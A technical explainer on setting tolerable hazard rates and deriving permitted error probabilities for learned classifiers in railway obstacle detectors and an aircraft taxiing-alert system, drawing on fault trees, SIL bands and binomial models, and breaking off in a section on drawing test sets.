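# Bounding the hazard rate of safety-critical systems that contain a learned classifier

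## What a tolerable hazard rate is, and what a learned classifier changes

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure or kill people, such as a railway signal, an aircraft's brakes or the emergency shut-down valve of a chemical plant. No such system can be perfectly safe, so engineers accept one once they can show that it will cause dangerous situations rarely enough. They measure this by the hazard rate, which is the expected number of times per hour of operation that the system enters a state that can lead to harm.

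Developers now want to put machine learning into these systems, often as a classifier, which assigns each input (a camera image, say) to one of a few classes such as "obstacle" and "clear track". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that separates the classes by fitting it to labelled examples. The resulting classifier gets some inputs wrong, and nobody can list those inputs beforehand. Bounding the hazard rate of such a system means working out, with stated confidence, how often the classifier can be wrong and how often its mistakes can lead to a hazard. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed this approach in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*.

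### From a missed obstacle to harm

Suppose a tree has fallen across a railway line, and an approaching train carries a camera that sends images to a classifier. The classifier labels the first image "clear track". Engineers call this error a missed detection. The opposite error, a false alarm, stops the train on an empty line and usually causes delay rather than danger.

The tree coming into view is a demand, an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The function here is to report any obstacle early enough for the train to stop. One misclassified image need not make it fail, because the camera delivers more images as the train approaches and the designer can require only some of them to be classified correctly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Its software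 processes twelve successive images and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. But if the classifier on the train misses the tree in image after image, the function fails. The function can also fail without a classification error, when the computer that runs the classifier breaks down, and Kaindl and Kramer point out that the analysis has to include this cause too.

After the failure, the train's control system holds the value "no obstacle" while a tree lies on the track. This state is the hazard. It leads to harm only if the driver also fails to notice the tree, or notices it when the train is going too fast to stop in time. The designers of the detection system have little influence over these later events, which is a good reason to set their limit on the hazard rate and leave the later events to the risk analysis.

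Terminology varies between industries. Civil aviation uses "failure condition" for what railway engineers call a hazard. Pai counts every wrong response of a model as a failure, whereas Kaindl and Kramer reserve the word for a component that can no longer perform its function at all. The important distinction is between an error, which is a wrong answer on a single input, and a failure, which occurs when a safety function does not do its job when a demand arrives.

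### Risk and the limits set on it

How rare a hazard has to be depends on the harm it can cause. Kaindl and Kramer, following the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, define risk as the combination of the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs. A hazard that causes bruises is therefore tolerable at a much higher rate than one that causes a derailment. Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic safety systems. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society, so the limit starts as a social choice made before any calculation.

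The tolerable hazard rate (THR) expresses that choice as a number for a particular hazard. Risk analysts can calculate it by dividing the frequency of harm that society accepts by the share of hazards that would lead to that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the accepted frequency is one fatal collision in 100 million hours of operation, and that one undetected obstacle in ten leads to a fatal collision. The THR for an undetected obstacle is then one in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Aviation authorities use quantitative safety objectives for the same purpose. For a failure condition classed as minor, which might slightly reduce safety margins or slightly raise the crew's workload, Pai gives the objective as 10⁻³ per flight hour, and the permitted rate falls as severity rises.

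IEC 61508 also sorts safety functions into four classes of required reliability, the safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 is the least demanding and SIL 4 the most. Each level has one band of tolerable failure for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out the bands, each of them ten times stricter than the one before. (The second edition of the standard is the one in force; The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.)

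| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of a safety function's probability of failure per demand. IEC illustrates it with an accident that would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A safety function with a factor of 80 makes the accident happen about once every 800 years instead, but doesn't make it less severe. Such a function may fail on one demand in 80, a probability of 0.0125, which lies in the SIL 1 band.

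HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, places the border between the two modes at one demand a year. A function that acts less often than that is idle nearly all the time, so what matters is whether it works when a demand comes. When demands are frequent or continuous, a demand soon follows almost any dangerous failure, so the number of failures per hour is more useful. An obstacle detector that meets several obstacles a year should therefore be measured in failures per hour. However, a classifier's errors are counted per image or per obstacle, and to compare them with an hourly limit, an engineer needs to know how many obstacles the system meets per hour of operation.

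Braband and Schäbe (2020) explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that analysts treat the control system as a black box and derive its SIL from the consequences of faulty behaviour. A system with a learned classifier therefore gets the same target as a system of relays in the same place. In their view, an assistance system that a human can always override would normally need no SIL, while autonomous driving would. The way an assessor decides whether the system has reached its target may differ.

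### Random failures, systematic failures and software

A SIL sets design requirements as well as a numerical target. According to SOE's *SILs explained*, the level determines the design measures for both hardware and systematic faults. This reflects an old distinction between these two causes of failure.

Random failures come from chance physical processes such as wear and stress. If a manufacturer has sold a million identical relays, engineers can count how many break per million hours and forecast the rate for the next batch. A systematic failure comes from the design, or from how people build, operate or maintain the system. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, defines it as a failure tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove. A wrong specification is the usual example. Every copy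 of the product contains the same fault and fails when the same conditions recur.

According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the idea of a safety integrity level grew out of the rising importance of systematic failures. IEC also quotes a British study that traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. In 65% of the incidents, then, the fault was in place before the system entered service. The sample is small, but a calculation that covered only worn-out components would have missed most of these incidents.

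Conventional software has only systematic faults. Code does not wear out, and the same input in the same state produces the same output, so a fault that causes a failure once will cause it again whenever those conditions recur. Standards writers have responded by requiring documented requirements, reviews, tests and independent checks, with more rigour where the possible harm is more severe. They mostly leave out probabilities. The guidance for airborne software deliberately avoids concepts of failure probability, as Pai notes, and instead assigns each item a development assurance level. Kaindl and Kramer report the same of the automotive standard ISO 26262, and add that the software part of IEC 61508 does not require quantification. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, called computer-based safety systems "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment" in its guide for inspectors.

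One long-standing exception is an annex to part 7 of IEC 61508, which offers a statistical method for software with a record of use, which new software lacks. Under this method, a program developed to SIL 1 rules may qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation, provided it has not changed at all.

The case for rigour assumes that a software fault is a departure from a specification, that a careful enough process will find most such departures, and that engineers can correct each one they find. The first assumption fails for a learned classifier. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a fallen tree looks like, so training examples stand in for the specification. Training then draws a general rule from a finite number of cases. Kaindl and Kramer stress that this kind of inference, called induction, does not preserve truth, so even correct examples can lead to a rule that is false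 for the next image. In a deep neural network, the rule is spread over many layers of numerical weights, so inspectors cannot find the fault by reading the rule. A team can therefore follow every prescribed step and still produce a classifier that is wrong some of the time. For this reason Kaindl and Kramer wanted to go further than Salay and Czarnecki, who in 2018 had adapted ISO 26262 to machine learning and kept its principle that sufficient rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

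### Why a fixed classifier has an error probability

After training, the classifier is a fixed program that always returns the same answer for the same image, so its errors are as systematic as those of any other software. Speaking of probability here may therefore look like a mistake.

Pai resolves the difficulty by locating the chance in the inputs. For every possible input the classifier is either right or wrong, permanently. Which input comes next, however, depends on the weather, the season, the time of day and what happens to have fallen on the line, and each kind of input has some long-run frequency. The error probability is the total probability of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

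*error probability = Σ w(x) · P(x)*

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, w(x) is 1 if the classifier is wrong on x and 0 if it is right, and the sum runs over all inputs in the conditions of use.

A toy example with four types of input illustrates the sum. Each type is a view containing an obstacle, so every error is a missed detection. The classifier works adequately in clear weather but misses every obstacle in fog. It goes into service on two lines, one inland and one on a foggy coast.

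| View with an obstacle | Classifier's answer | Share of obstacles, inland line | Share of obstacles, coastal line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | right | 0.790 | 0.64 |
| Clear night | right | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| Foggy day | wrong | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| Foggy night | wrong | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| **Error probability** | | **0.010** | **0.20** |

The classifier misses one obstacle in 100 on the inland line and one in five on the coastal line, even though the program is identical on both and nothing in it is random. Suppose also that an obstacle comes into view once in 1,000 hours and that each miss produces the hazard. The hazard rate is then 0.001 × 0.010, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, inland and 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour on the coast. Both rates are far above the invented THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The classifier could miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000 to meet that THR at this rate of obstacles.

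A classifier's error probability therefore depends on its conditions of use, and a figure quoted without them means little. Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The test sample also has to match these conditions. If testers draw 1,000 obstacle views at random from the inland line, they should find about 10 misses. If they instead collect 250 views of each type to balance the sample, they will find 500 misses. Only the first test estimates the inland error probability directly. The usual statistical methods require such a sample, whose members are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that none influences another and all come from one unchanging distribution. Successive images of the same tree are not independent, because if the first shows fog, the second will too. Pai concedes that his images of runway signs are not i.i.d. either.

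Pai also proves that the failure probability defined above equals a two-class classifier's generalisation error, which is its expected loss on new inputs, if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Any result from machine learning theory that limits this error therefore also limits the failure probability, which a safety engineer can use in a hazard analysis.

The same sum would apply to conventional software, because a faulty program also fails on a fixed set of inputs, which have some probability of occurring. The classifier differs mostly in practical ways. Its developers cannot aim for a faultless version, so they need to know how much error is left. They work with samples of its inputs from the beginning, and its errors are common enough for a reasonably sized test to reveal some. A well-made conventional program may pass every test its developers run. The tests then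 put an upper limit on its failure probability, but there are no failures from which to estimate it.

Braband and Schäbe count the classifier's errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures. In their SIL 1 example, they split the permitted 0.1 failures per demand into 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. Safety engineers disagree on whether such a sum may include systematic errors. Recommended practice in aviation is to include only hardware failures in a numerical fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of lower-level failures lead to a hazard. Pai includes a learned component and describes this as a departure from convention.

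### The proposal of 2020

Nobody can calculate the error probability from its definition, because that would require knowing every input the classifier gets wrong and exactly how often each occurs. Kaindl and Kramer proposed a loop for estimating it. The developers prepare data and train the classifier as usual, then estimate its error probability by controlled experiments and compute a generalisation error bound. This bound is an upper limit on the true error probability, typically the share of wrong answers on the training data plus a correction for the model's flexibility. It holds unless the data happened to be misleading, which has a small probability δ. If the bound is too high, the developers add data, above all edge cases and near misses, and repeat the process. Once it is low enough, they use the bound and the measured error in the hazard analysis, which treats the classifier like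 a relay with a known failure rate. The engineers then check the resulting hazard rate against the THR.

They use the bound in this last step because the measured error may be low by luck. A classifier with a true error probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of passing 50 tests without a mistake, and an analysis that then took its error probability to be zero would be worthless.

Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the loop's hand-picked edge cases change the distribution of the data. In the toy example, a few hundred extra views in fog might eliminate the classifier's errors there, but fog would no longer make up 1% of the data, and the share of errors on the enlarged set would no longer represent the error rate on the inland line. Kaindl and Kramer therefore ask for care and call their procedure a heuristic use of statistics, though still more reliable than measured errors alone. Repeating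 the loop also makes a failed bound more likely. If each round's bound may fail with probability δ, the chance that at least one of five bounds fails can reach 5δ, so developers who repeat the loop until a bound is low enough should claim less confidence than the last round suggests.

To handle inputs unlike the training data, Kaindl and Kramer borrow the idea of an applicability domain from chemical risk assessment. This is the region in which a model may interpolate between known cases, and outside it the classifier should decline to answer. They conjecture that engineers could assign a separate failure probability to each operating situation, as they do for different temperatures in hardware. The toy classifier would then have one figure for clear weather and another for fog. They leave to future work a mechanism that recognises the current situation and picks the right figure.

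Kaindl and Kramer's vision paper contains no trained classifier, numerical THR or calculated hazard rate. They acknowledge that the best bounds they could cite for deep networks still differed from the measured error "by magnitudes". For example, if a classifier errs on 1% of its inputs and the bound is a hundred times higher, the bound is 100%, which gives no useful guarantee. The bounds did rank models roughly correctly, and Kaindl and Kramer suggested using them for now to choose between candidates.

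Their closing expectation that the risks of such systems "will be precisely known" goes too far. Even a tight bound gives only a ceiling on the risk and a degree of confidence in it. That is enough to accept a system if the ceiling is below the limit, and it is the most the method could provide. A year later, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) still listed going from performance on a data set to performance in operation among its main challenges, along with finding tractable ways to relate the two errors.

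From the first limit to the final assessment, the work runs in this order:

1. Name the hazard and set its THR by a risk analysis.
2. Work back from the THR, through the fault tree and the expected number of demands, to the error probability that the classifier may have.
3. State the operational design domain, collect data from it and train the classifier.
4. Estimate the error probability from test data, training data and any service experience.
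5. If the system has several channels, find out how often they err together.
6. Combine the estimates into an upper bound on the hazard rate, with its confidence, and compare it with the THR. If it is too high, add data or change the design, and repeat.
7. Watch for departures from the tested conditions once the system is in use.
8. Submit the whole argument to an independent assessor.

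## Setting the limit and deriving the error probability the classifier may have

After risk analysts set the tolerable hazard rate (THR), engineers divide it among the parts that can cause the hazard. They then convert the classifier's share from a rate per hour into the highest permitted error probability per demand, such as a train meeting an obstacle. The division usually changes the result by less than a factor of two. The conversion can change it far more, because estimates of how often a train meets an obstacle can differ by a factor of hundreds or even thousands.

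### The limit for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a detector for unstaffed freight trains that run on ordinary open lines at up to 120 km/h. The hazard, as in the example of the fallen tree, is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The paper sets the THR for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the least strict edge of the SIL 3 band, because a collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train.

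The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour comes from a discussion in *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation*, by Rangra and colleagues, and was not derived again. That paper analyses the risk of a few example functions to find out what makes safety targets for driverless trains hard to determine. The railway standards did not settle the matter either, because in 2023 they did not yet cover trains without a driver. The figure is therefore a reasonable working value, but not the result of an agreed calculation.

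The argument from the number of people on board also leaves out most of the people trains kill. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues found in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (2022) that collisions caused only about 1% of the casualties on European railways in 2019. Every year 250 to 300 people die at level crossings, and moving trains kill more than 600 others, not counting suicides. A freight train is no less dangerous to these people than a passenger train. If the detector has to protect them too, its THR needs a justification that includes them.

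The German project ATO-RISK examined the limit in more detail. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned it to derive criteria for accepting the risks of automated trains on the federal network. Germany has too few data for a fully quantitative analysis. Uncertainty in only a few inputs can spread the result of such an analysis over more than a factor of ten, which is too wide to determine even the SIL. The project therefore chose a semi-quantitative method. Analysts list the ways a function can fail and assign each failure to an accident category based on a severe but credible outcome. They then account for barriers, meaning anything else that could still prevent the accident, and read the THR from a matrix. The matrix reflects the level of safety Germany accepts on its main lines today. The project can also use codes of practice where rules for a hazard already exist, as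 Kinas and colleagues describe in the conference volume *SRSS 2023 Tagungsband* (2023).

According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the ATO-RISK project confirmed SIL 3 as the strictest level that obstacle detection should need, and worked out technical and operating conditions in which a lower level might be enough. They expect future standards to ask for nothing stricter than SIL 3. However, this confirmation applies only within the project's scope. The project's accident category for hitting an obstacle assumes an object that blocks only part of the train's path, such as a fallen tree or a forgotten brake shoe. The project excludes obstacles deliberately placed on the line, and another train standing on the line would fall into a different category.

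### The driver as the standard

A developer can also compare the detector with the driver it replaces instead of calculating a tolerable risk. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that the European regulation on railway risk assessment gives three grounds for accepting a risk: the system follows codes of practice, it compares well with a similar system that has proved acceptably safe in use, or an explicit estimate shows that the risk is acceptable. They argue that the driver can serve as the similar system. The regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, and they report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to a human eye. A detector with a different kind of sensor must be at least as safe, and its developer must show this by another comparison or on one of the other two grounds.

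Rosić and colleagues derive the same standard from the European Union's aim of preserving the existing level of safety on its railways. They think a detector must handle obstacles at least as safely as a train driver, and they see no strong argument for demanding more.

Nobody has yet measured this standard well. Accident records are a poor measure because most encounters with obstacles end without harm. Denmark, which has the most detailed European records of such events, counted 199 serious and minor accidents with obstacles in 2019 and more than 1,200 risky events that did not become accidents. Rosić and colleagues add that the records do not classify obstacles finely enough and that they count some collisions as failures even though the driver reacted in time and reduced the damage as far as possible.

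To fill the gap, Rosić and colleagues asked 68 Serbian train drivers, with an average of 21.7 years of experience, about the dangerous events in their careers. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

| Obstacle | Collisions | Near misses | Share that ended without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 53 | 255 | 83% |
| Level crossing | 69 | 217 | 76% |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 | 67% |
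| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 | 67% |
| Another train | 7 | 6 | 46% |

Most of the drivers gave exact numbers only for collisions with trains, landslides and people, and estimated the rest. The shares are also weak evidence about detection, since the person in a near miss often avoids being hit by stepping off the track.

Tagiew and Balaji cite a much lower figure from accident data for an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Drivers there could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions, whereas 77% of all events in the Serbian survey ended without a collision. The two sources probably disagree because they count different events. Neither gives the probability that a driver fails to see an obstacle, because a driver can see an obstacle and still hit it. In German field experiments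 that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. A heavy train at 100 km/h covers 240 metres in under nine seconds and needs a far longer distance to stop.

The most systematic data come from a second German project, ATO-Sense, which tested 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared about 800 metres ahead, in colours of high or low contrast, while the train ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw a cube. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 711 reaction times and detection distances. But neither the project's report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is needed to calculate a hazard rate. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving it from the raw data or running new experiments.

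Even a complete count would probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles. On a typical route they met eight cubes in about half an hour and knew that more were coming, whereas in practice a driver may go months without meeting a dangerous obstacle. ATO-RISK's report contains error probabilities for drivers in various cases of obstacle detection, but they come from theoretical human reliability analysis, which Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic of the available methods.

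The two standards could differ greatly in strictness. Suppose that a driver misses one obstacle in 1,000 and that a train meets two obstacles a day, close to the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues assume. The driver then causes the hazard about 8 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, over 800 times the THR of 10⁻⁷. A detector could match this driver and still fail the numerical limit. A developer should therefore ask the authority which standard it will apply before collecting any data.

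### Dividing the limit among hardware, software and classifier

Once the THR is fixed, engineers draw a fault tree to find which failures can cause the hazard. The failures are connected by OR gates and AND gates. At an OR gate, any one of the lower events can cause the event above it, so their rates add up (nearly exactly, when they are small). At an AND gate, all the lower events have to occur, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent. A detector with one camera, one computer and one classifier has mostly OR gates, because the failure of any part can make it miss the obstacle. The failure rates allotted to the parts must then add up to no more than the THR.

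For a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an engineer might allow 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardware and 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the classifier, and keep 1 × 10⁻⁸ in reserve. These shares are invented, but their exact values matter little, because Braband and Schäbe's equal split between hardware and algorithm would give the classifier 5 × 10⁻⁸, and even perfect hardware would raise its share only to 10⁻⁷.

Conventional software usually gets no share of the limit, because engineers rely on a rigorous development process instead of a failure probability. Gleirscher and colleagues require developers to follow SIL 4 rules for this software, then assume that no systematic fault remains. The example includes a reserve in case one does, though nobody can prove that the reserve is large enough.

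Three kinds of cause remain in the fault tree of Gleirscher and colleagues: transient hardware faults, permanent hardware failures, and obstacles that the image analysis misses. In their calculations, missed obstacles dominated the hazard rate, and faults in the sensors and in the unit that compares results did not contribute significantly. Most of the hazard rate limit should therefore be allocated to the classifier, because making the hardware more reliable would reduce the total by almost nothing.

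Other railway systems can provide some of the risk reduction that the detector would otherwise have to provide. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, show how to take credit for them. They analysed the modules that drive an automated train, but not the ones that perceive obstacles. Before assigning integrity levels, they listed the existing barriers outside these modules, such as automatic train protection, which independently keeps a train from going too fast. Railways designed these barriers for trains with drivers, so Foreste and Viacava also had to evaluate how well the barriers would work without one. They assume the barriers are fully independent of the new modules.

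The system's designers had assumed that the driving module could have Basic Integrity, the lowest and cheapest class, but even with this credit, Foreste and Viacava could not confirm that this is enough. Train protection helps an obstacle detector even less, because it enforces speed limits but has no information about a tree that has just fallen, and a driverless train has no driver who might notice the tree.

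### From an hourly limit to a probability per demand

The classifier's share is still a rate per hour, while its errors occur per demand. The following formula connects the two:

*hazard rate = demand rate × P(miss given a demand) × P(no other barrier acts)*

The demand rate is the number of obstacles per hour, the next factor is the probability that the classifier fails to report an obstacle in time, and the last factor is the probability that nothing else prevents the hazard after such a miss. Solving for the miss probability gives the requirement:

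*P(miss given a demand) ≤ classifier's share of the THR ÷ (demand rate × P(no other barrier acts))*

If the classifier's share is 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, one obstacle appears every 1,000 hours on average, and there is no other barrier, the classifier may miss 7 × 10⁻⁵ of the obstacles, or about one in 14,000. If a second, independent device catches 90% of these misses, the last factor is 0.1 and the classifier may miss about one obstacle in 1,400.

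Each barrier may enter the calculation only once. If analysts have already raised the THR because a driver may notice the obstacle in time, the engineer must not count the driver again in the last factor, because that would relax the requirement twice for the same barrier. The last factor should contain only barriers that act before the hazard occurs.

The demand rate is the least certain number in the formula. Gleirscher and colleagues use two demands in 24 hours, a rate they do not derive from records, and include occasions when the images are too degraded to use, for example in dense fog. For a rough comparison, the 68 drivers in the Serbian survey reported 743 dangerous events in about 1,476 years of combined experience. If we assume that each driver spent 1,500 hours a year at the controls, that is one dangerous event in about 3,000 hours. Objects that endangered the train accounted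 for only 81 of the events, or one in about 27,000 hours. The next table assigns the whole THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour to the classifier and assumes no other barrier.

| Demand rate | Where the rate comes from | Highest permitted miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 24 hours | Assumption of Gleirscher and colleagues | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Invented example | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 3,000 hours | All dangerous events in the Serbian survey | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
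| 1 in 27,000 hours | Only objects that endangered the train | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |

The requirement is more than 2,000 times looser in the last row than in the first, although the THR and the classifier are the same. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published results in 2023 that neither learned nor conventional image classification could achieve a failure probability below 0.02 at the time. If such a classifier missed 2% of obstacles, the hazard rate would be about 17,000 times the THR at the demand rate in the first row, but only about seven times the THR at the rate in the last. Gleirscher and colleagues combine several detectors because a single one would exceed the THR by so much at their own demand rate.

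This gives developers an incentive to assume a low demand rate, so an assessor should ask for evidence of it. The Serbian figures are based on memory and an assumed number of driving hours, and would not hold for a line with more level crossings or trees. The demands counted must also match the harm for which the analysts set the THR. If a developer counts only large objects on the line, the resulting requirement does not specify how well the classifier must detect people.

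### The aircraft braking aid worked in full

Pai continues the derivation down to a single image. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Pai adapts it from Dmitriev and colleagues, who assessed the same system in 2024, and divides the limit as they did. The pilots' own lookout remains the main barrier, and the alert helps only if they are distracted, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor and permits it 10⁻³ times per flight hour. This limit is already more lenient because of the pilots' lookout, which the later calculation does not count again.

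The fault tree translates this objective into a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ classifier failures per flight. The aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is half of this, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which fits an aircraft that meets one sign while taxiing out and another while taxiing in. An average flight lasts four hours, so the demand rate in the formula above is 0.5 signs per hour. The hazard rate is then 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the permitted rate.

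An alert can be missing even when all the equipment works, because the classifier has failed to recognise the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues left this case out of their earlier fault tree, because they treated a missing alert as the same thing as the loss of the alert function. Pai adds the case to the tree separately before using it.

Since the software needs six detections in 12 images, it fails to confirm the sign if the classifier misses it in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss on one image. If the misses are independent of one another and equally likely on every image, their number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly *k* misses is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12, times *pᵏ* for the misses, times (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ for the detections. Adding up the cases that lead to failure gives:

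*P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12*

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 12 images. For example, C(12, 7) is 792. The table shows the recomputed sum for Pai's two values of *p*.

| Missed images out of 12 | Probability if *p* = 0.1 | Probability if *p* = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 or more | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
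| **Failure to confirm the sign** | **5.0 × 10⁻⁵** | **2.02 × 10⁻⁴** |

Pai's limit of 0.124 is correct to three decimal places. The exact solution is about 0.12385, so a classifier with an error probability of 0.124 would cause the system to exceed the objective by just under 1%. The stricter value of 0.1 would use only a quarter of what the objective allows. A classifier that misses the sign in one image out of ten would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000.

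Pai limits the classifier's true error probability to 0.124 and its share of misses in a test to 0.1. The gap between these limits allows for error in the test itself, and Pai uses half of it to calculate how many test samples the developers need.

The limit per image also depends heavily on the number of detections that the software requires. Solving the same equation for neighbouring thresholds gives these limits:

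| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that cause a failure | Highest miss probability per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |

A designer can thus relax the requirements on the classifier by letting fewer detections confirm a sign. This causes more false alarms, because a few mistaken detections are then enough to confirm a sign that does not exist. Pai does not yet calculate false alarms, and admits that the requirements are therefore too optimistic.

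Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a limit of 0.19 misses per image using the Poisson distribution, which only approximates the binomial here. Pai considers the justification for these values weak. For these values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the budget for the whole flight and is twice the objective for one sign.

### When the 12 images fail together

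All these values assume that misses are independent, but misses on consecutive images of the same sign are not. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system should detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. At this speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while stopping at maximum deceleration. This leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. To fit all 12 images into this time, the camera must deliver about ten per second. Conditions such as low sun, a dirty lens or grass half hiding the sign will hardly change between the first image and the last.

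In the extreme case, the classifier gets all 12 images of a sign right or all 12 wrong. If *p* = 0.1, the probability of missing a sign is then also 0.1, which is 500 times the objective, and the rule about six detections no longer helps.

Much weaker dependence is enough to exceed the limit. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the images at random in ordinary conditions, but misses all 12 when the sun is low behind the sign, which happens on one approach in 100. Its overall miss rate is about 6%, well within the 10% requirement, but it fails on slightly more than one approach in 100, about 50 times the objective. Even if it made no mistakes in any other condition, it could miss all 12 images on at most one approach in 5,000 and still meet the objective. That would raise the miss rate per image by 0.02 percentage points, which a test that only checks whether the rate is below 10% would not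 detect.

Pai replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must not use it to verify them. For that, they have to test the finished system with real image sequences, including whatever the images have in common. Pai also claims that the requirements meet the objective by construction, and that any actual behaviour that satisfies them will meet it too.

The restriction on verification is right, and it makes the method as a whole sound. One of Pai's requirements is the objective itself, that the probability of failing to detect a sign must be less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If engineers show directly on real approaches that the system meets this requirement, it is acceptable no matter how its errors cluster.

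The claim about construction, however, fails for the requirement on single images, because the construction assumes an independence that real images lack. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between perfect and always wrong, and that requirements derived from it therefore describe the tolerable worst case. But classifiers with the same miss rate of 0.1 can behave differently. If no sign is ever missed in seven or more of its 12 images, the system never fails. If misses come in groups of exactly seven, it fails on 17% of approaches, more than when all 12 images fail together. If misses are independent, it fails on 0.005% of approaches, close to the favourable end of this range. Guaranteeing the objective under any dependence would require a miss rate per image below about 0.00012, roughly a thousandth of Pai's limit.

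A classifier can also fail the requirement on single images and still be safe. For example, a classifier might always miss the sign in the first four images, when the sign is small and far away, and always detect it in the other eight. It would be wrong on a third of the images but still confirm every sign.

The same objection applies to another of Pai's requirements, which limits the share of misses in one set of 12 to 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation of the binomial distribution for *p* = 0.1. Three misses exceed this limit, although the system tolerates six. Even with independent errors, a classifier that just meets the 0.1 requirement would miss three or more times on 11% of approaches.

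The figure of 0.1 is still useful during development, because developers can check the error rate against it on labelled images long before they have enough complete approaches. A classifier far above 0.1 probably needs more training. In acceptance testing, however, each demand is an approach to a sign, so the test has to count missed signs over approaches with the same mix of light, weather and airports that the aircraft will meet in service.

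## Measuring the error probability on test data

A test can show that a classifier's error probability is below its limit only if it contains enough independent demands. If a detector may miss one obstacle in 10,000, about 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough at 95% confidence. A single detector that has to meet a hazard rate limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour with two demands a day needs about 2.5 million such encounters. Collecting encounters to which the formulas apply is harder than calculating these numbers, and mistakes in collecting them can invalidate a result even if the arithmetic is correct.

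### Drawing the test set

Test encounters should arise as they will in service. The most direct way is to choose trips at random from the timetable of the intended lines, record them completely, and test the classifier on every obstacle that came into view. A team that cannot wait for enough real obstacles can stage some, but then has to weight the results. For example, to correct the balanced test from the inland line, testers multiply each type's miss rate by its share of the obstacles on that line and add the products, which gives 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010, the true error probability. Testers also need evidence for the weights, because an error in the assumed share of fog directly changes the result.

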